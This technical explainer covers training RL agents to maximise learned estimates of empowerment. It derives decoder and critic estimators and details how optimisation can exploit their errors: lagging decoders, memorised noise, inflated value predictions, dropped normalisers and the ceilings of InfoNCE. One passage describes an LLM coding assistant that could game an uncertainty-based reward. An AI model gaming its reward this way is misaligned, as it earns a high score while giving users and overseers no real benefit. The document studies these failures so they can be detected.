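# Training agents to maximise a learned estimate of empowerment: how the estimate gets exploited and what can be done about it

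## What is empowerment, and how does a neural network estimate it?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choices can determine what it observes later. A robot arm has more empowerment next to a pile of blocks than with nothing in reach. The idea comes from artificial life research. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were looking for a utility function that would suit any organism or machine, so that designers would not have to invent a new one for every task. They noticed that many specific goods bring more options, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Othello players had similarly begun to treat "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, as the sign of a good position.

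Counting moves is generally too crude, because different actions may have the same result and a single action may have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed their measure from information theory. A computer can calculate it exactly in a small world, but in a large one neural networks have to estimate it from experience. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained agents to seek out states where the estimate is high.

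### Mutual information and the four rooms

The building block is mutual information: how many bits knowing one variable gives, on average, about another. For an action A and an outcome S,

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

Here H(A), the entropy of A, is an observer's uncertainty about the action before seeing the outcome, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The difference H(A) − H(A | S) also equals the average of log₂ [p(a, s) / (p(a) p(s))] over all pairs of action and outcome, weighted by how often each pair occurs. The ratio compares how often an action and an outcome occur together with how often they would if they were independent.

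Suppose an agent in a hall has four actions, each leading to a different room, and picks one at random with equal probability. Before seeing which room the agent enters, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about the action. Seeing the room removes all of it, so the mutual information between the action and the room is 2 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the same figure for the middle cell of a small grid with moves up, down, left and right.

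If the floor is slippery, so that 10% of moves end in one of the other three rooms at random, an observer who sees the agent in the north room should believe with probability 0.9 that it chose north, and give each other action a probability of about 0.033. That belief has an entropy of 0.63 bits, so the mutual information falls from 2 bits to 2 − 0.63 ≈ 1.37 bits, a loss of nearly a third.

Mutual information depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it always goes north, the room it reaches gives no information about its action, so the mutual information is zero even on a dry floor. To get a measure that depends only on the situation, information theorists treat the link from action to outcome as a communication channel, described by the probability of each outcome given each action. The *channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can produce.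 The four actions in the hall are symmetric, so choosing them with equal probability maximises the mutual information, and the capacities are the 2 bits and 1.37 bits already worked out.

Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as exactly this capacity, for a channel that runs from the agent's next n actions to its sensor reading n steps later:

Empowerment = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ)

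The maximum ranges over all probability distributions on action sequences. If every sequence has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach. On an open grid where an agent can move in four directions or stand still, it can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives 5.9 bits. From a corner it can reach 21, which gives 4.4 bits, so an agent that seeks empowerment will leave the corner.

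The definition of empowerment refers to the agent's sensor, so the choice of what to observe determines what counts as control. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if the sensor registers only the page, but different results if it also registers the hands. The formula doesn't rank one kind of control above another, and Klyubin and colleagues accepted this openly. Their agent in a dark world keeps its eyes if it can also produce a flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

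### Potential and effective empowerment

Empowerment in the strict sense concerns what an agent could do. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) stresses that the distribution of actions that achieves the capacity differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent follows. The agent works out how much it could affect the world from each place, then goes to the place where it could affect it most. It need not take any of the actions it considered in working this out.

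*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the capacity *potential empowerment* and the mutual information that an agent's actual behaviour achieves *effective empowerment*. It credits the distinction to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, who called effective empowerment "actualized". In the paper's example, a hiker who climbs to a peak from which many trails descend, and stays there, has high potential empowerment, while one who walks down a different trail each time has high effective empowerment. In the hall of four rooms, an agent that always goes north has a potential empowerment of 2 bits and an effective empowerment of zero. An agent that tosses a coin between north and south has an effective empowerment of 1 bit.

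Ji and colleagues write both in terms of skills instead of fixed action sequences. A skill is a policy selected by a code z: the agent receives z and then reacts to what it sees, step by step, in the manner that z prescribes. If π stands for a whole set of skills, s₀ for the state where a skill begins and S₊ for a state at a random later time, then

E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | s₀), with the skills in π

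E_pot(s₀) = the maximum of E_eff(π, s₀) over all sets of skills π

The change matters in practice because a fixed sequence of a hundred motor commands will topple most walking robots, whereas a skill can correct for a stumble. The change also means that any particular set of skills gives a lower bound on potential empowerment, which is the maximum over all candidate sets.

### Why exact calculation fails

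The usual exact method for computing empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with a distribution over action sequences and calculates how much each sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome. It then shifts probability towards the sequences whose outcomes differ most, and repeats both steps until the distribution stops changing. The algorithm requires the probability of every final state under every sequence.

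Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state that the computation needed to calculate empowerment exactly grows as N^K × S², where N is the number of actions, K is the number of steps in the horizon and S is the number of states. Five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences, and on a grid of 400 cells the product is about half a billion, which a computer can handle easily. Over twenty steps there are roughly 10¹⁴ sequences. The number of states grows even faster. A single movable box multiplies the states of a room by the number of places the box can be. If the agent sees a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels and every image counts as a state, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ states. Continuous positions or forces can't be enumerated, and in most environments of interest the transition probabilities are unknown anyway.

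### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende replaced the enumeration with a guessing game. The agent, in state s, draws a sequence of actions from a distribution they call the source. It carries the sequence out and observes the final state s′. A network called the decoder receives s and s′ and assigns a probability to each sequence that might have led from one to the other, one action at a time, with each guess depending on the one before. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the sequence the agent really took. Averaged over many trials, and with the entropy of the source added, the scores give the estimate:

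I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log q(a | s′, s)

where q is the decoder's probability. The formula is the mutual information from before, with the decoder's belief standing in for the correct one. An imperfect belief can only lower the exact average, which is why the sign is ≥ and why the estimate is called a variational lower bound.

In the slippery hall, a partly trained decoder might assign a probability of 0.7 to north and 0.1 to each other action when given the north room. A successful move then contributes log₂ 0.7 + 2 ≈ 1.49 bits and a slip contributes log₂ 0.1 + 2 ≈ −1.32 bits. With nine successes to one slip, the average is about 1.20 bits. A decoder that assigned 0.9 to north and 0.033 to each of the others would give the true value of 1.37, so the 0.17-bit shortfall comes entirely from the first decoder's underconfidence.

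The decoder and the source have to improve together. The decoder learns by supervised training on the agent's past experience to predict the actions from the start and end states. The source shifts towards action sequences that the decoder can recover, giving each a probability proportional to the exponential of the decoder's average score for it. This shift takes the place of the maximum in the definition. The normalising constant of the resulting distribution gives the empowerment of the state, but calculating it would again require a sum over all sequences, so Mohamed and Rezende trained another network to predict it from the state alone. Once trained, that network can estimate the empowerment of any state in one pass.

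This scheme is attractive because it needs only samples of what happened, not the environment's transition probabilities. In test rooms with at most 400 states, where the exact answer was available, the learned map of empowerment peaked in the same places as the exact one. For a pair of connected rooms, the two maps correlated at 1.00, with an R² of 0.90. This would fit an estimate that ranks places correctly but gets the level of empowerment somewhat wrong, and the ranking is what matters when choosing where to go. However, the test covered only small, static worlds, where the decoder had few opportunities for error.

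The same method gives a reward for each step. In Belikov's notation, an agent with policy π that takes action a receives log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s). This reward is high when the action is easy to identify afterwards but was hard to predict beforehand. For skills, the reward is log q(z | s₀, s₊) − log p(z). With eight equally likely skills, a decoder that always identifies the right one yields a reward of 3 bits.

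### Scoring pairs with a critic

A decoder must spread its probability over everything it might have to guess, and the total must come to one. For long action sequences or large continuous codes such a network is hard to build. The alternative is a *critic*, a network f(x, y) that gives any number it likes to a pair, here a choice x and an outcome y. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, set out the decoder bound and the main critic bounds in one notation, and show that the critic bounds follow from the decoder bound when an unnormalised score replaces the decoder's probability. (Reinforcement-learning papers also use "critic" for the network that predicts future reward. That one is called the value network here.)

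Training contrasts real pairs with shuffled ones, in which each outcome meets a choice from a different trial. One way to turn the scores into an estimate is the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

I(X; Y) ≥ average of f over real pairs − log ( average of e^f over shuffled pairs )

*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a neural method, usually called MINE. Each round draws a batch of real pairs, shuffles one side to get the contrasting pairs, evaluates the formula and adjusts the critic to raise the result. With natural logarithms, the estimate is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). In the slippery hall, the best possible critic gives 1.28 to a pair that matches and −2.01 to one that does not. The average of e^f over shuffled pairs is then exactly 1, so the second term is zero, and the first is 0.95 nats, the same 1.37 bits as before. The inequality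 holds for exact averages, but Poole and colleagues point out that the formula evaluated on a finite sample gives neither a lower nor an upper bound.

The other common formula is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It works like a multiple-choice test. Given an outcome, the critic has to pick the choice that produced it from a line-up of K, of which the other K − 1 come from other trials:

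I(X; Y) ≥ average over i of log ( e^f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / mean over j of e^f(xⱼ, yᵢ) )

Because the real pair also appears in the denominator, the estimate can never exceed log K, and it varies less from batch to batch than the Donsker–Varadhan estimate. However, it tends to be too low. On the dry floor, where the true value is 2 bits, a perfect critic gives an estimate of about 1.32 bits with K = 4, because the wrong answers are often the same action as the right one. With K = 64, the estimate is about 1.97 bits. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show that some shortfall remains for every finite K. They also show that InfoNCE determines the critic's scores only up to an arbitrary offset for each outcome, so the raw scores are not estimates of information.

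### Two loops: the SEE algorithm

Training has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, networks learn to estimate how much control the agent has in each state. In the outer loop, a policy receives that estimate as its reward and learns to reach states where the estimate is high. The policy's behaviour in turn determines which states the networks are trained on.

The current example is SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment"), which Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. It has a skill policy, which carries out skills, and a potential policy, which seeks states from which those skills succeed. The skill policy's success from a state measures how much control the agent has there.

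In an episode with a simulated four-legged robot, the potential policy acts for 100 steps and stops in some state s₀. The algorithm then draws a skill code z, a random point on a sphere, and the skill policy, given that code, acts for 300 steps. The agent therefore practises its skills starting from states the potential policy reaches.

A critic, which Ji and colleagues call a classifier, learns by InfoNCE to tell the skill in use from random ones. Its score has a restricted form:

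f(s, s₊, z) = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s)) / 0.1

The network φ places every state at a point on a learned map, and the score is high when the agent has moved across that map in the direction z. The later state s₊ comes after a random delay, about 100 steps on average in the robot tasks. From the critic the skill policy gets its reward at each step:

reward = f(s₀, s′, z) − λ × log ( mean of e^f(s₀, s′, zⱼ) over 1,024 skills )

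The subtracted term removes the arbitrary offset in the critic's scores, and with λ = 1 the reward estimates information. Because the term also discourages exploration, SEE keeps λ at 0 for the first 30% of training, raises it steadily over the next 50% and holds it at 1 for the rest. The reward is therefore not an estimate of empowerment early in training.

A value network learns to predict the discounted total of these rewards for a given state and skill. To score a state, SEE draws eight skills, uses the value network to predict the total for each from that state, and gives the potential policy the average as its reward. The potential policy is thus trained to maximise one network's prediction of the scores that a second network will give to the behaviour of a third. If the critic fits perfectly and the values are exact, the expected score cannot exceed the true potential empowerment,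 but Ji and colleagues note that such assumptions fail for networks in practice.

The design limits the critic in several ways. The critic trains only on recent experience, so that its estimates reflect the current skills. In the robot tasks, it receives states with random noise added, so it cannot identify skills from differences smaller than the noise. The designers can also restrict its inputs. In Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, the critic receives only the agent's inventory, while the policies receive the full observation. Otherwise, control over hunger or health would also count as empowerment, and agents could learn unwanted skills such as losing health. With these choices, agents learned to gather materials and make tools without any reward from the game.

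### Why maximise it, and what can go wrong

Training an agent to maximise its own empowerment is meant to avoid the need for a hand-written reward. An agent that keeps its options open should be well placed for whatever task comes next, an idea that Salge, Glackin and Polani called the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. The motive for maximising a human's empowerment is assistance and safety. A helper can widen a person's options without knowing what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, add two reasons for measuring power: capable AI systems may tend to acquire it, and people may lose it through many small transfers that nobody notices. Their channel runs from the human's actions to what happens afterwards and includes the robot's policy, so the robot can increase or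 reduce its capacity. They do not claim that the resulting measure is a safe objective.

Any such training risks a *Goodhart effect*, in which optimising a measure makes it diverge from what it stands for. In Belikov's example, a programmer trains a Donsker–Varadhan critic and shuffles outcomes across the whole batch, mixing trials that began in different states. The critic then measures how much the state and the action together reveal about the outcome. Under the current policy, that number may rise and fall with exploration. But an agent trained to maximise it gets no reward for reaching a wider range of states, and can do well by staying in a few places where outcomes are easy to predict.

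With empowerment, the divergence can arise in two ways. In *estimator exploitation*, the agent finds states or behaviours where the estimate exceeds the control it actually has. In *useless control*, the estimate may be accurate, but the agent controls features that matter to nobody, such as tiny changes of position. A better estimator can help with estimator exploitation, but it would still give useless control a high score.

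## Can the estimate rise when real empowerment does not?

The estimate may rise when real empowerment does not, because real training often breaks the conditions that should prevent this. Under those conditions, the decoder's estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information, however poor the decoder. Errors in the decoder should therefore make the estimate too low, and the agent should gain nothing by causing them.

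### Why a bad decoder reports too little

David Barber and Felix Agakov published the underlying inequality in 2003, and Mohamed and Rezende later applied it to empowerment. Suppose an agent in state s₀ draws a skill code z from a distribution p(z), carries out the skill and reaches s₊. The true mutual information is the entropy of the code plus the average of log p(z | s₀, s₊), the correct belief about the code given the outcome. The estimate, L, uses the decoder's belief q instead. Subtracting one from the other cancels the entropies:

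I(Z; S₊ | s₀) − L = average over outcomes of Σ p(z | s₀, s₊) log [ p(z | s₀, s₊) / q(z | s₀, s₊) ]

The sum runs over all codes z. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Setting x = q/p and averaging with weights p gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ q − Σ p = 0, and inverting the ratio reverses the sign. So L ≤ I, with equality when q matches p. In the slippery hall, the underconfident decoder's shortfall of 0.17 bits is this divergence.

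The proof holds for any policy and any decoder, however inaccurate. A confidently wrong decoder can even push the estimate below zero, although the true value is never negative. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, trained DIAYN, a skill-learning method, in six simple simulated settings and got estimates between −0.3 and −0.7 nats in all six.

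The proof assumes that the decoder's probabilities sum to one, that p(z) is the distribution the codes were drawn from, and that the average is taken over outcomes the current policy produces.

### The policy-improvement theorem

In an appendix to *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues also use the inequality to prove that, under ideal conditions, a round of training does not lower the true mutual information. They credit an earlier version to *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016).

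Fix the starting state and the distribution of codes. A round begins by fitting the decoder exactly to the current policy, so that the estimate equals the true information. The decoder then stays fixed while the policy improves against it, which can only raise the score. By the inequality, the new policy's true information is at least as high as the score it gets from the old decoder. So

new true information ≥ new policy's score under the old decoder ≥ old true information

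Suppose an agent in the hall has two equally likely skills. Skill 1 always goes north, while skill 2 goes north half the time and south the other half. The true mutual information between skill and room is 0.31 bits. A perfect decoder gives skill 2 a reward of 1 bit for reaching the south room and −0.58 bits for reaching the north room, so the improved policy sends skill 2 south every time. The true value is now 1 bit, but the old decoder's estimate is only 0.71 bits, because it still assigns skill 2 a one-in-three probability when the agent reaches the north room. Refitting the decoder raises the estimate to 1 bit.

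If training worked like this, a rising estimate would always reflect rising control. But Ji and colleagues concede that "in practical settings with function approximation, these assumptions do not hold." Function approximation here means using neural networks, so this applies to every large-scale method, including their own.

### A decoder that lags behind the policy

In practice the decoder is always somewhat out of date. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the decoder learns from stored experience produced by earlier policies and is used as an approximation for the current policy. Letting the decoder lag can also make training more stable. Gregor and colleagues found that training with neural networks failed while the reward kept shifting, and succeeded when they held the reward fixed for a while. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021),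 in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary goal-reaching is the extreme case, in which the decoder never learns, so the bound is very loose but training is stable.

An outdated decoder can make the estimate move in the wrong direction, although it cannot by itself make the estimate too high, because the inequality still holds. With four skills on a dry floor, two going north and two south, the true information and the estimate are both 1 bit. If one skill from each pair then starts going to the east or west room instead, so that every skill has its own room, the true information doubles to 2 bits. But the decoder has not been trained on the new rooms and gives each skill a probability of 0.25 there, which scores zero, so the estimate drops to 0.5 bits. A policy that returns to the two familiar rooms raises the estimate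 back to 1 bit while halving the true information.

An agent therefore gains from a lagging decoder by behaving as the decoder predicts. Levy and colleagues argue that this is a main reason earlier methods learned so few skills. Their decoder receives the parameters of the policy it evaluates. When they removed that input, the measured information in their simplest room fell from 8.0 nats to 4.1.

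Uneven underestimates can also send an agent to the wrong place. Gregor and colleagues built a grid world in which a wrong move sends the agent to a trap, and the safe moves alternate from square to square in a chessboard pattern. Because moves sometimes fail, an agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions soon loses track of which moves are safe. Empowerment computed over fixed sequences was therefore highest in a narrow corridor, although an agent that observed its position as it moved could move freely around the open square. A related bias arises in a version of their method that uses the actions themselves as the code. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that randomness in the environment distorts this version's reward and that training then settles on inferior behaviour.

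### Scoring the decoder on its own training data

Overestimates arise because the inequality applies to the exact average over everything the policy might produce. In practice, a computer averages over a finite batch of trials, often one that the decoder has already trained on.

A robot that cannot move has zero empowerment, but its estimated empowerment can still be high. For example, the robot might have eight equally likely skills and a noisy camera, so that every trial ends with a slightly different image. A large enough decoder can memorise which skill went with which image. If it gives the right skill a probability of 0.99 on those trials, the estimate is 2.99 bits. If the decoder is just as confident about new images, where it can only be right one time in eight on average, the estimate on new trials is about −5.3 bits.

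Critics have the same problem. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) warns that these estimates can keep growing as the critic fits chance patterns in a finite sample. InfoNCE estimates stop growing at their ceiling, but estimates from SMILE, a clipped variant of the Donsker–Varadhan estimator, can grow past it. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), estimates on the training data began below the true value and then climbed as the networks fitted finer structure. Noise makes the problem worse where the agent has the most control. Song and Ermon (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that, under some conditions, the variance of estimators such as MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information.

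An agent could inflate the estimate by seeking places full of incidental detail that never repeats, such as a flickering screen. This works only if the decoder scores trials it has already trained on, which happens when the decoder and the policy train on the same stored experience. In the Craftax-Classic version of SEE, the classifier trains on separate runs that branch from copied states, so its training data does not include the policy's own trials.

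### A value network that errs upward

SEE rewards the potential policy with the value network's predictions of the classifier's scores. The theorem covers exact values, but a network's predictions can be too high or too low.

A policy that maximises the predictions will favour states where they are too high. These errors can also spread, because a value network usually learns from a target that combines the immediate reward with its own prediction for the next state. If it overestimates one state, it comes to overestimate the states that lead there. The potential policy could then score well by going to an overestimated state and staying there. Practising skills from that state should eventually lower the prediction, if the classifier's scores are accurate.

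In the robot tasks, SEE has another source of upward error. To get more use out of each trial, it replaces the skill the agent was attempting with the one that best fits what happened. In the slippery hall, an agent that tried to go north but slipped into the east room would be recorded as having tried to go east. If every trial were relabelled this way, a correct decoder would score each one at log₂(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.85 bits, and the value network would learn to predict 1.85 when the true value is 1.37. The estimate would count chance outcomes as control, and the policy would have little reason to choose its actions carefully, since every action would seem to succeed. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling introduces bias and causes some skills to collapse, but they keep it because it helps the method scale.

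### A score without its normaliser

A critic's raw score is not a probability. To turn it into a decoder, one has to divide by a total over all possible skills, which gives

log [ q(z | s, s₊) / p(z) ] = f(s, s₊, z) − log ( mean of e^f over skills )

SEE leaves out the second term early in training, when λ is 0. It builds on the skill-learning method of Zheng and colleagues, which leaves the term out of the policy's reward throughout training. When they included it, their simulated four-legged robot failed to discover skills.

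Without the normaliser, which is the log of the mean of e^f over all skills, the score has no ceiling. The skills point equally in all directions, so f averages zero over them. Because the exponential function curves upward, the normaliser cannot be negative, and dropping it can only raise the score. For the four-legged robot, SEE uses two-dimensional skills. If the robot moves a distance of 1 across the learned map, exactly in the direction of its skill, the raw score is 10 nats. The normaliser would subtract 7.94, leaving 2.06 nats. At a distance of 2, the robot's reward doubles to 20 nats, but the normalised score rises only to 2.41 because the skills are only slightly easier to tell apart.

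A policy can therefore raise the estimate by moving further across the map. This is partly intended, because it makes the agent explore. In Craftax-Classic, agents trained with λ at 0 throughout unlocked more than nine of the game's 22 achievements, the most for any value of λ that Ji and colleagues tried. The learned values were no longer a lower bound on empowerment at that setting, so a faulty estimate does not always lead to worse behaviour.

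### A code that depends on the starting state

The estimate compares the decoder's belief with p(z), the probability of the code before anyone sees the outcome. If the code depends on where the agent starts, the right comparison is with p(z | s₀). Using p(z) instead measures the joint information:

I(Z; S₀, S₊) = I(Z; S₀) + I(Z; S₊ | S₀)

Only the last term is control. The first measures how much the starting state reveals about the code before the agent has done anything.

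Suppose an agent can choose its own code and always chooses "north" in the hall. A decoder that sees the starting state learns to predict "north" there every time. With p(z) set to 0.25, the score is 2 bits, even though the agent never chooses anything else in the hall. An agent could exploit this by always using the same skill in a given place.

SEE blocks the direct route by drawing the code at random after the potential policy has stopped. In the robot tasks, however, its classifier trains on pairs of states taken from the middle of a skill. An agent told to go north is already some way north by then, so the earlier state in the pair reveals the code. Ji and colleagues accept this because a classifier trained only on true starting states overfitted to them. The skill policy's reward still compares each later state with the true starting state, where the code was random. Once fully normalised,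 that reward is again a lower bound on the conditional information, though perhaps a loose one. The classifier's own training score, however, would be too high if someone reported it as empowerment.

### States the agent has never tried

When an agent has never tried its skills in a state, there are no outcomes to average, so a network can only extrapolate from what it learned in other states. Gregor and colleagues found that a decoder tends to underestimate empowerment in new states because it usually guesses the wrong skill. The resulting low reward discourages the agent from returning.

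A network that predicts empowerment directly from the state has no such tendency. It may give a high value to an untested ledge because the ledge looks like the open ground beside it. An agent could then be rewarded for reaching the ledge, and the error would last as long as the agent never tried its skills there. SEE rewards the potential policy for the states it passes through, but skills begin only where that policy stops. When Ji and colleagues instead trained the skills only from each episode's initial state, the potential policy no longer reached the centre of the arena reliably, yet the average estimate still rose during training. The comparison used only three random seeds.

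### Differences and upper bounds

Some objectives are not lower bounds even in theory. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains a robot to increase the influence of a human's actions on the future. The method learns two scores for a future state, one that takes the human's action into account and one that ignores it, and rewards the robot with the difference. If both scores were exact, the average difference would equal the conditional mutual information, apart from a constant.

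With imperfect models, the errors pull in opposite directions. If each score corresponds to a proper probability distribution, then

average difference = true information − D₁ + D₂

where D₁ is the KL divergence of the model that includes the human's action from the truth and D₂ that of the model that ignores it. A mistake in the first model lowers the reward, as before, but a mistake in the second raises it. The robot could therefore profit by steering towards situations that the second model predicts badly, even if the human has little influence there. The paper rightly notes that a constant offset would not affect training, but D₂ can vary from state to state.

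Upper bounds carry a similar risk. Since I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S), the uncertainty about a discrete action is at least as large as the information the action carries about the future, and it can be far larger. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant on the idea that a language model's uncertainty marks a person's key decision points. Uncertainty is also high where the choice hardly matters, such as when naming a variable. An assistant rewarded for uncertainty alone could earn a high reward by handing control to the person at such points.

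### Telling exploitation from useless control

All these mechanisms make the estimate differ from true empowerment. An agent can also raise its true empowerment in a way that is no use to anyone, in which case a decoder that gives a high estimate is correct. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that for any number of skills and any distance, however small, there is a continuous environment where the skills are all distinct but their outcomes lie within that distance of one another. Empowerment can therefore grow without limit as the number of skills grows, even though all the skills can earn almost the same under any smoothly varying reward.

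Such useless control can look identical to estimator exploitation from the outside. Suppose two robots stand almost still, each with eight skills and an empowerment estimate of 3 bits. The first can set its knee to any of eight angles spaced a hundredth of a degree apart, and its sensor can detect the difference. The second cannot control its knee, and its decoder has memorised sensor noise. Both robots would score nearly zero on a measure of distance travelled.

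To tell the two robots apart, an experimenter could return each one to the same state many times, draw a code at random each time and run the current skills. The experimenter would then train a new decoder on some of these trials and use the rest to re-estimate empowerment. The estimate should stay at 3 bits for the first robot and fall to about zero or below for the second. An external measure, such as the ground covered or the goals reached, would then show whether the first robot's control is useful.

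In such a test, a high score on enough new trials is strong evidence of real control because of the inequality, but a low score could mean either little control or a poor new decoder. *Neural Entropic Estimation* (2019) notes that, for neural estimates in general, a separate validation set can reveal overfitting, but underfitting is hard to detect without knowing the true value. In a small world, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute that value.

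One of SEE's own variants shows why the test matters. When Ji and colleagues trained the classifier on the conditional information in the four-legged robot task, the estimate was high but the potential policy hardly moved the robot. They concluded that the decoder and the policies had overfitted to small perturbations. Their measures of movement show that the behaviour was poor, but not whether the skills really controlled those perturbations.

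## How large are the errors, and how does optimisation select them?

The size of an error depends first on the formula used to estimate empowerment. An InfoNCE estimate has a ceiling, so it can greatly underestimate a large empowerment but can overestimate a small one only up to that ceiling. A Donsker–Varadhan estimate has no ceiling, so its error can be arbitrarily large. Optimisation makes overestimation worse because a policy trained to maximise the estimate tends to end up in the states where the estimate is most inflated.

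### The InfoNCE ceiling

An InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log K, where K is the number of candidate pairs from which the critic picks the real one. With K = 1,024, the limit is 10 bits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives a short proof of the log K limit.

The estimate flattens as it nears the ceiling. Suppose an agent has 1,024 equally likely skills, each leading to a different place, so the true information is 10 bits. With K = 1,024, a perfect critic gives about 9.2 bits, because the line-up contains duplicates. If the agent learns 32 times as many distinct skills, the true value rises to 15 bits but the estimate rises only to 9.97. Another 32-fold increase in skills raises the true value to 20 bits but adds only 0.03 to the estimate. At that point, a small error in the critic affects the policy's reward more than a large gain in control does.

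*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* shows this ceiling on Gaussian data whose true mutual information is known. With batches of 128, the InfoNCE estimate followed the true value until it levelled off at about 7 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 128. Doubling the batch size K raises the ceiling by only one bit but quadruples the number of scores the critic has to compute per batch.

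### No ceiling, and a variance that grows with control

The Donsker–Varadhan formula subtracts the logarithm of an average over shuffled pairs, and a few rare pairs can dominate that average. For the agent with 1,024 skills, a nearly ideal critic might assign 10 bits to a skill paired with its own destination and −10 bits to any other pair. If the average is taken over all possible shuffled pairs, the formula gives the correct 10 bits. But only one shuffled pair in 1,024 matches, so a batch of 100 shuffled pairs has a 91% chance of containing no match, and the estimate is then 20 bits. If exactly one pair matches, the estimate is 6.6 bits.

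Song and Ermon prove the general result that, even with the ideal critic, the variance of the MINE estimate is at least about (e^I − 1)/n when n is large, where I is the true information in nats and n is the number of shuffled pairs. A standard deviation of 0.1 nats therefore requires more than 100,000 shuffled pairs at 10 bits and more than 100 million at 20 bits. A less accurate critic can give a lower variance, but also gives a looser bound.

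Taking the logarithm of a noisy average pushes the estimate upward, so the errors don't cancel out over many batches. *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) isolated this effect by giving each formula the true critic, which ruled out training error. On Gaussian data with about 12.8 nats of information, the Donsker–Varadhan estimate was far too high for small batches, while InfoNCE was too low and barely varied. A policy trained on thousands of small batches would get the same upward bias in every one.

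### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

A better formula can't remove the problem entirely. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) study methods that compute a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and are correct with 99% probability, whatever distribution the samples come from. They prove that when N is at least 50, the bound is, with 96% probability, at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, however large the true information. A thousand samples can therefore guarantee no more than about 27 bits, and a million no more than about 47. The number of samples has to grow exponentially with the information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also states. Belghazi and colleagues had claimed much slower growth for MINE, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof of that claim.

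The limit exists because a sample can't reveal events too rare to appear in it. If 1,000 trials have 1,000 different outcomes, there may be a hundred million equally likely outcomes or infinitely many, since repeats would be unlikely in either case. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the outcome, which is 26.6 bits for a hundred million equally likely outcomes, so a method that has to be right in both cases can't safely give an estimate above that.

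The theorem is less restrictive for empowerment than it sounds. Many estimates in this field are only a few bits. The theorem also covers methods that assume nothing about the distribution, whereas here the algorithm draws the skill codes itself, so their entropy is known and the only unknown in a decoder's estimate is its average score. If the decoder never assigns a probability below some fixed minimum, N new trials give that average with an error that shrinks as 1/√N. The theorem matters more for critics that estimate the information between unrestricted actions and rich observations.

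McAllester and Stratos also compared estimators on Gaussian data, with batches of 128 (for which the InfoNCE ceiling is 4.85 nats). All figures are in nats:

| True information | Donsker–Varadhan | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These are best cases, since McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator to bring its final value as close as possible to the truth. They warn that the Donsker–Varadhan and MINE estimates were highly unstable without this tuning. The last column is their own method, which fits one model to a variable alone and another to the same variable given its partner, then subtracts the second entropy from the first. It did very well here, where the model had the correct Gaussian form. However, its estimate is neither a lower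 nor an upper bound, and a poor fit of the first model raises it. An agent could exploit that error just as it could exploit the difference-based reward for assisting humans.

### Estimates that fail basic checks

An estimate that is always wrong by the same factor still ranks states correctly, so Song and Ermon tested whether estimators at least respect the basic properties of mutual information. Two independent variables should share no information. Processing a variable, or adding a processed copy of it, should not increase the information it shares with another. Two independent copies of a pair should have twice the mutual information of one.

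The tests used handwritten digits and small photographs, and each method estimated the information between an image and its own top rows. No estimator passed every test on both sets of images. MINE failed the processing test on the digits. All the critic-based methods, including InfoNCE, failed the doubling test unless only a few rows were visible. With more rows, their estimate for two independent images was about the same as for one. A method that modelled the images directly gave almost exactly double the estimate for two images, but it failed the independence test and did badly on the processing test with photographs.

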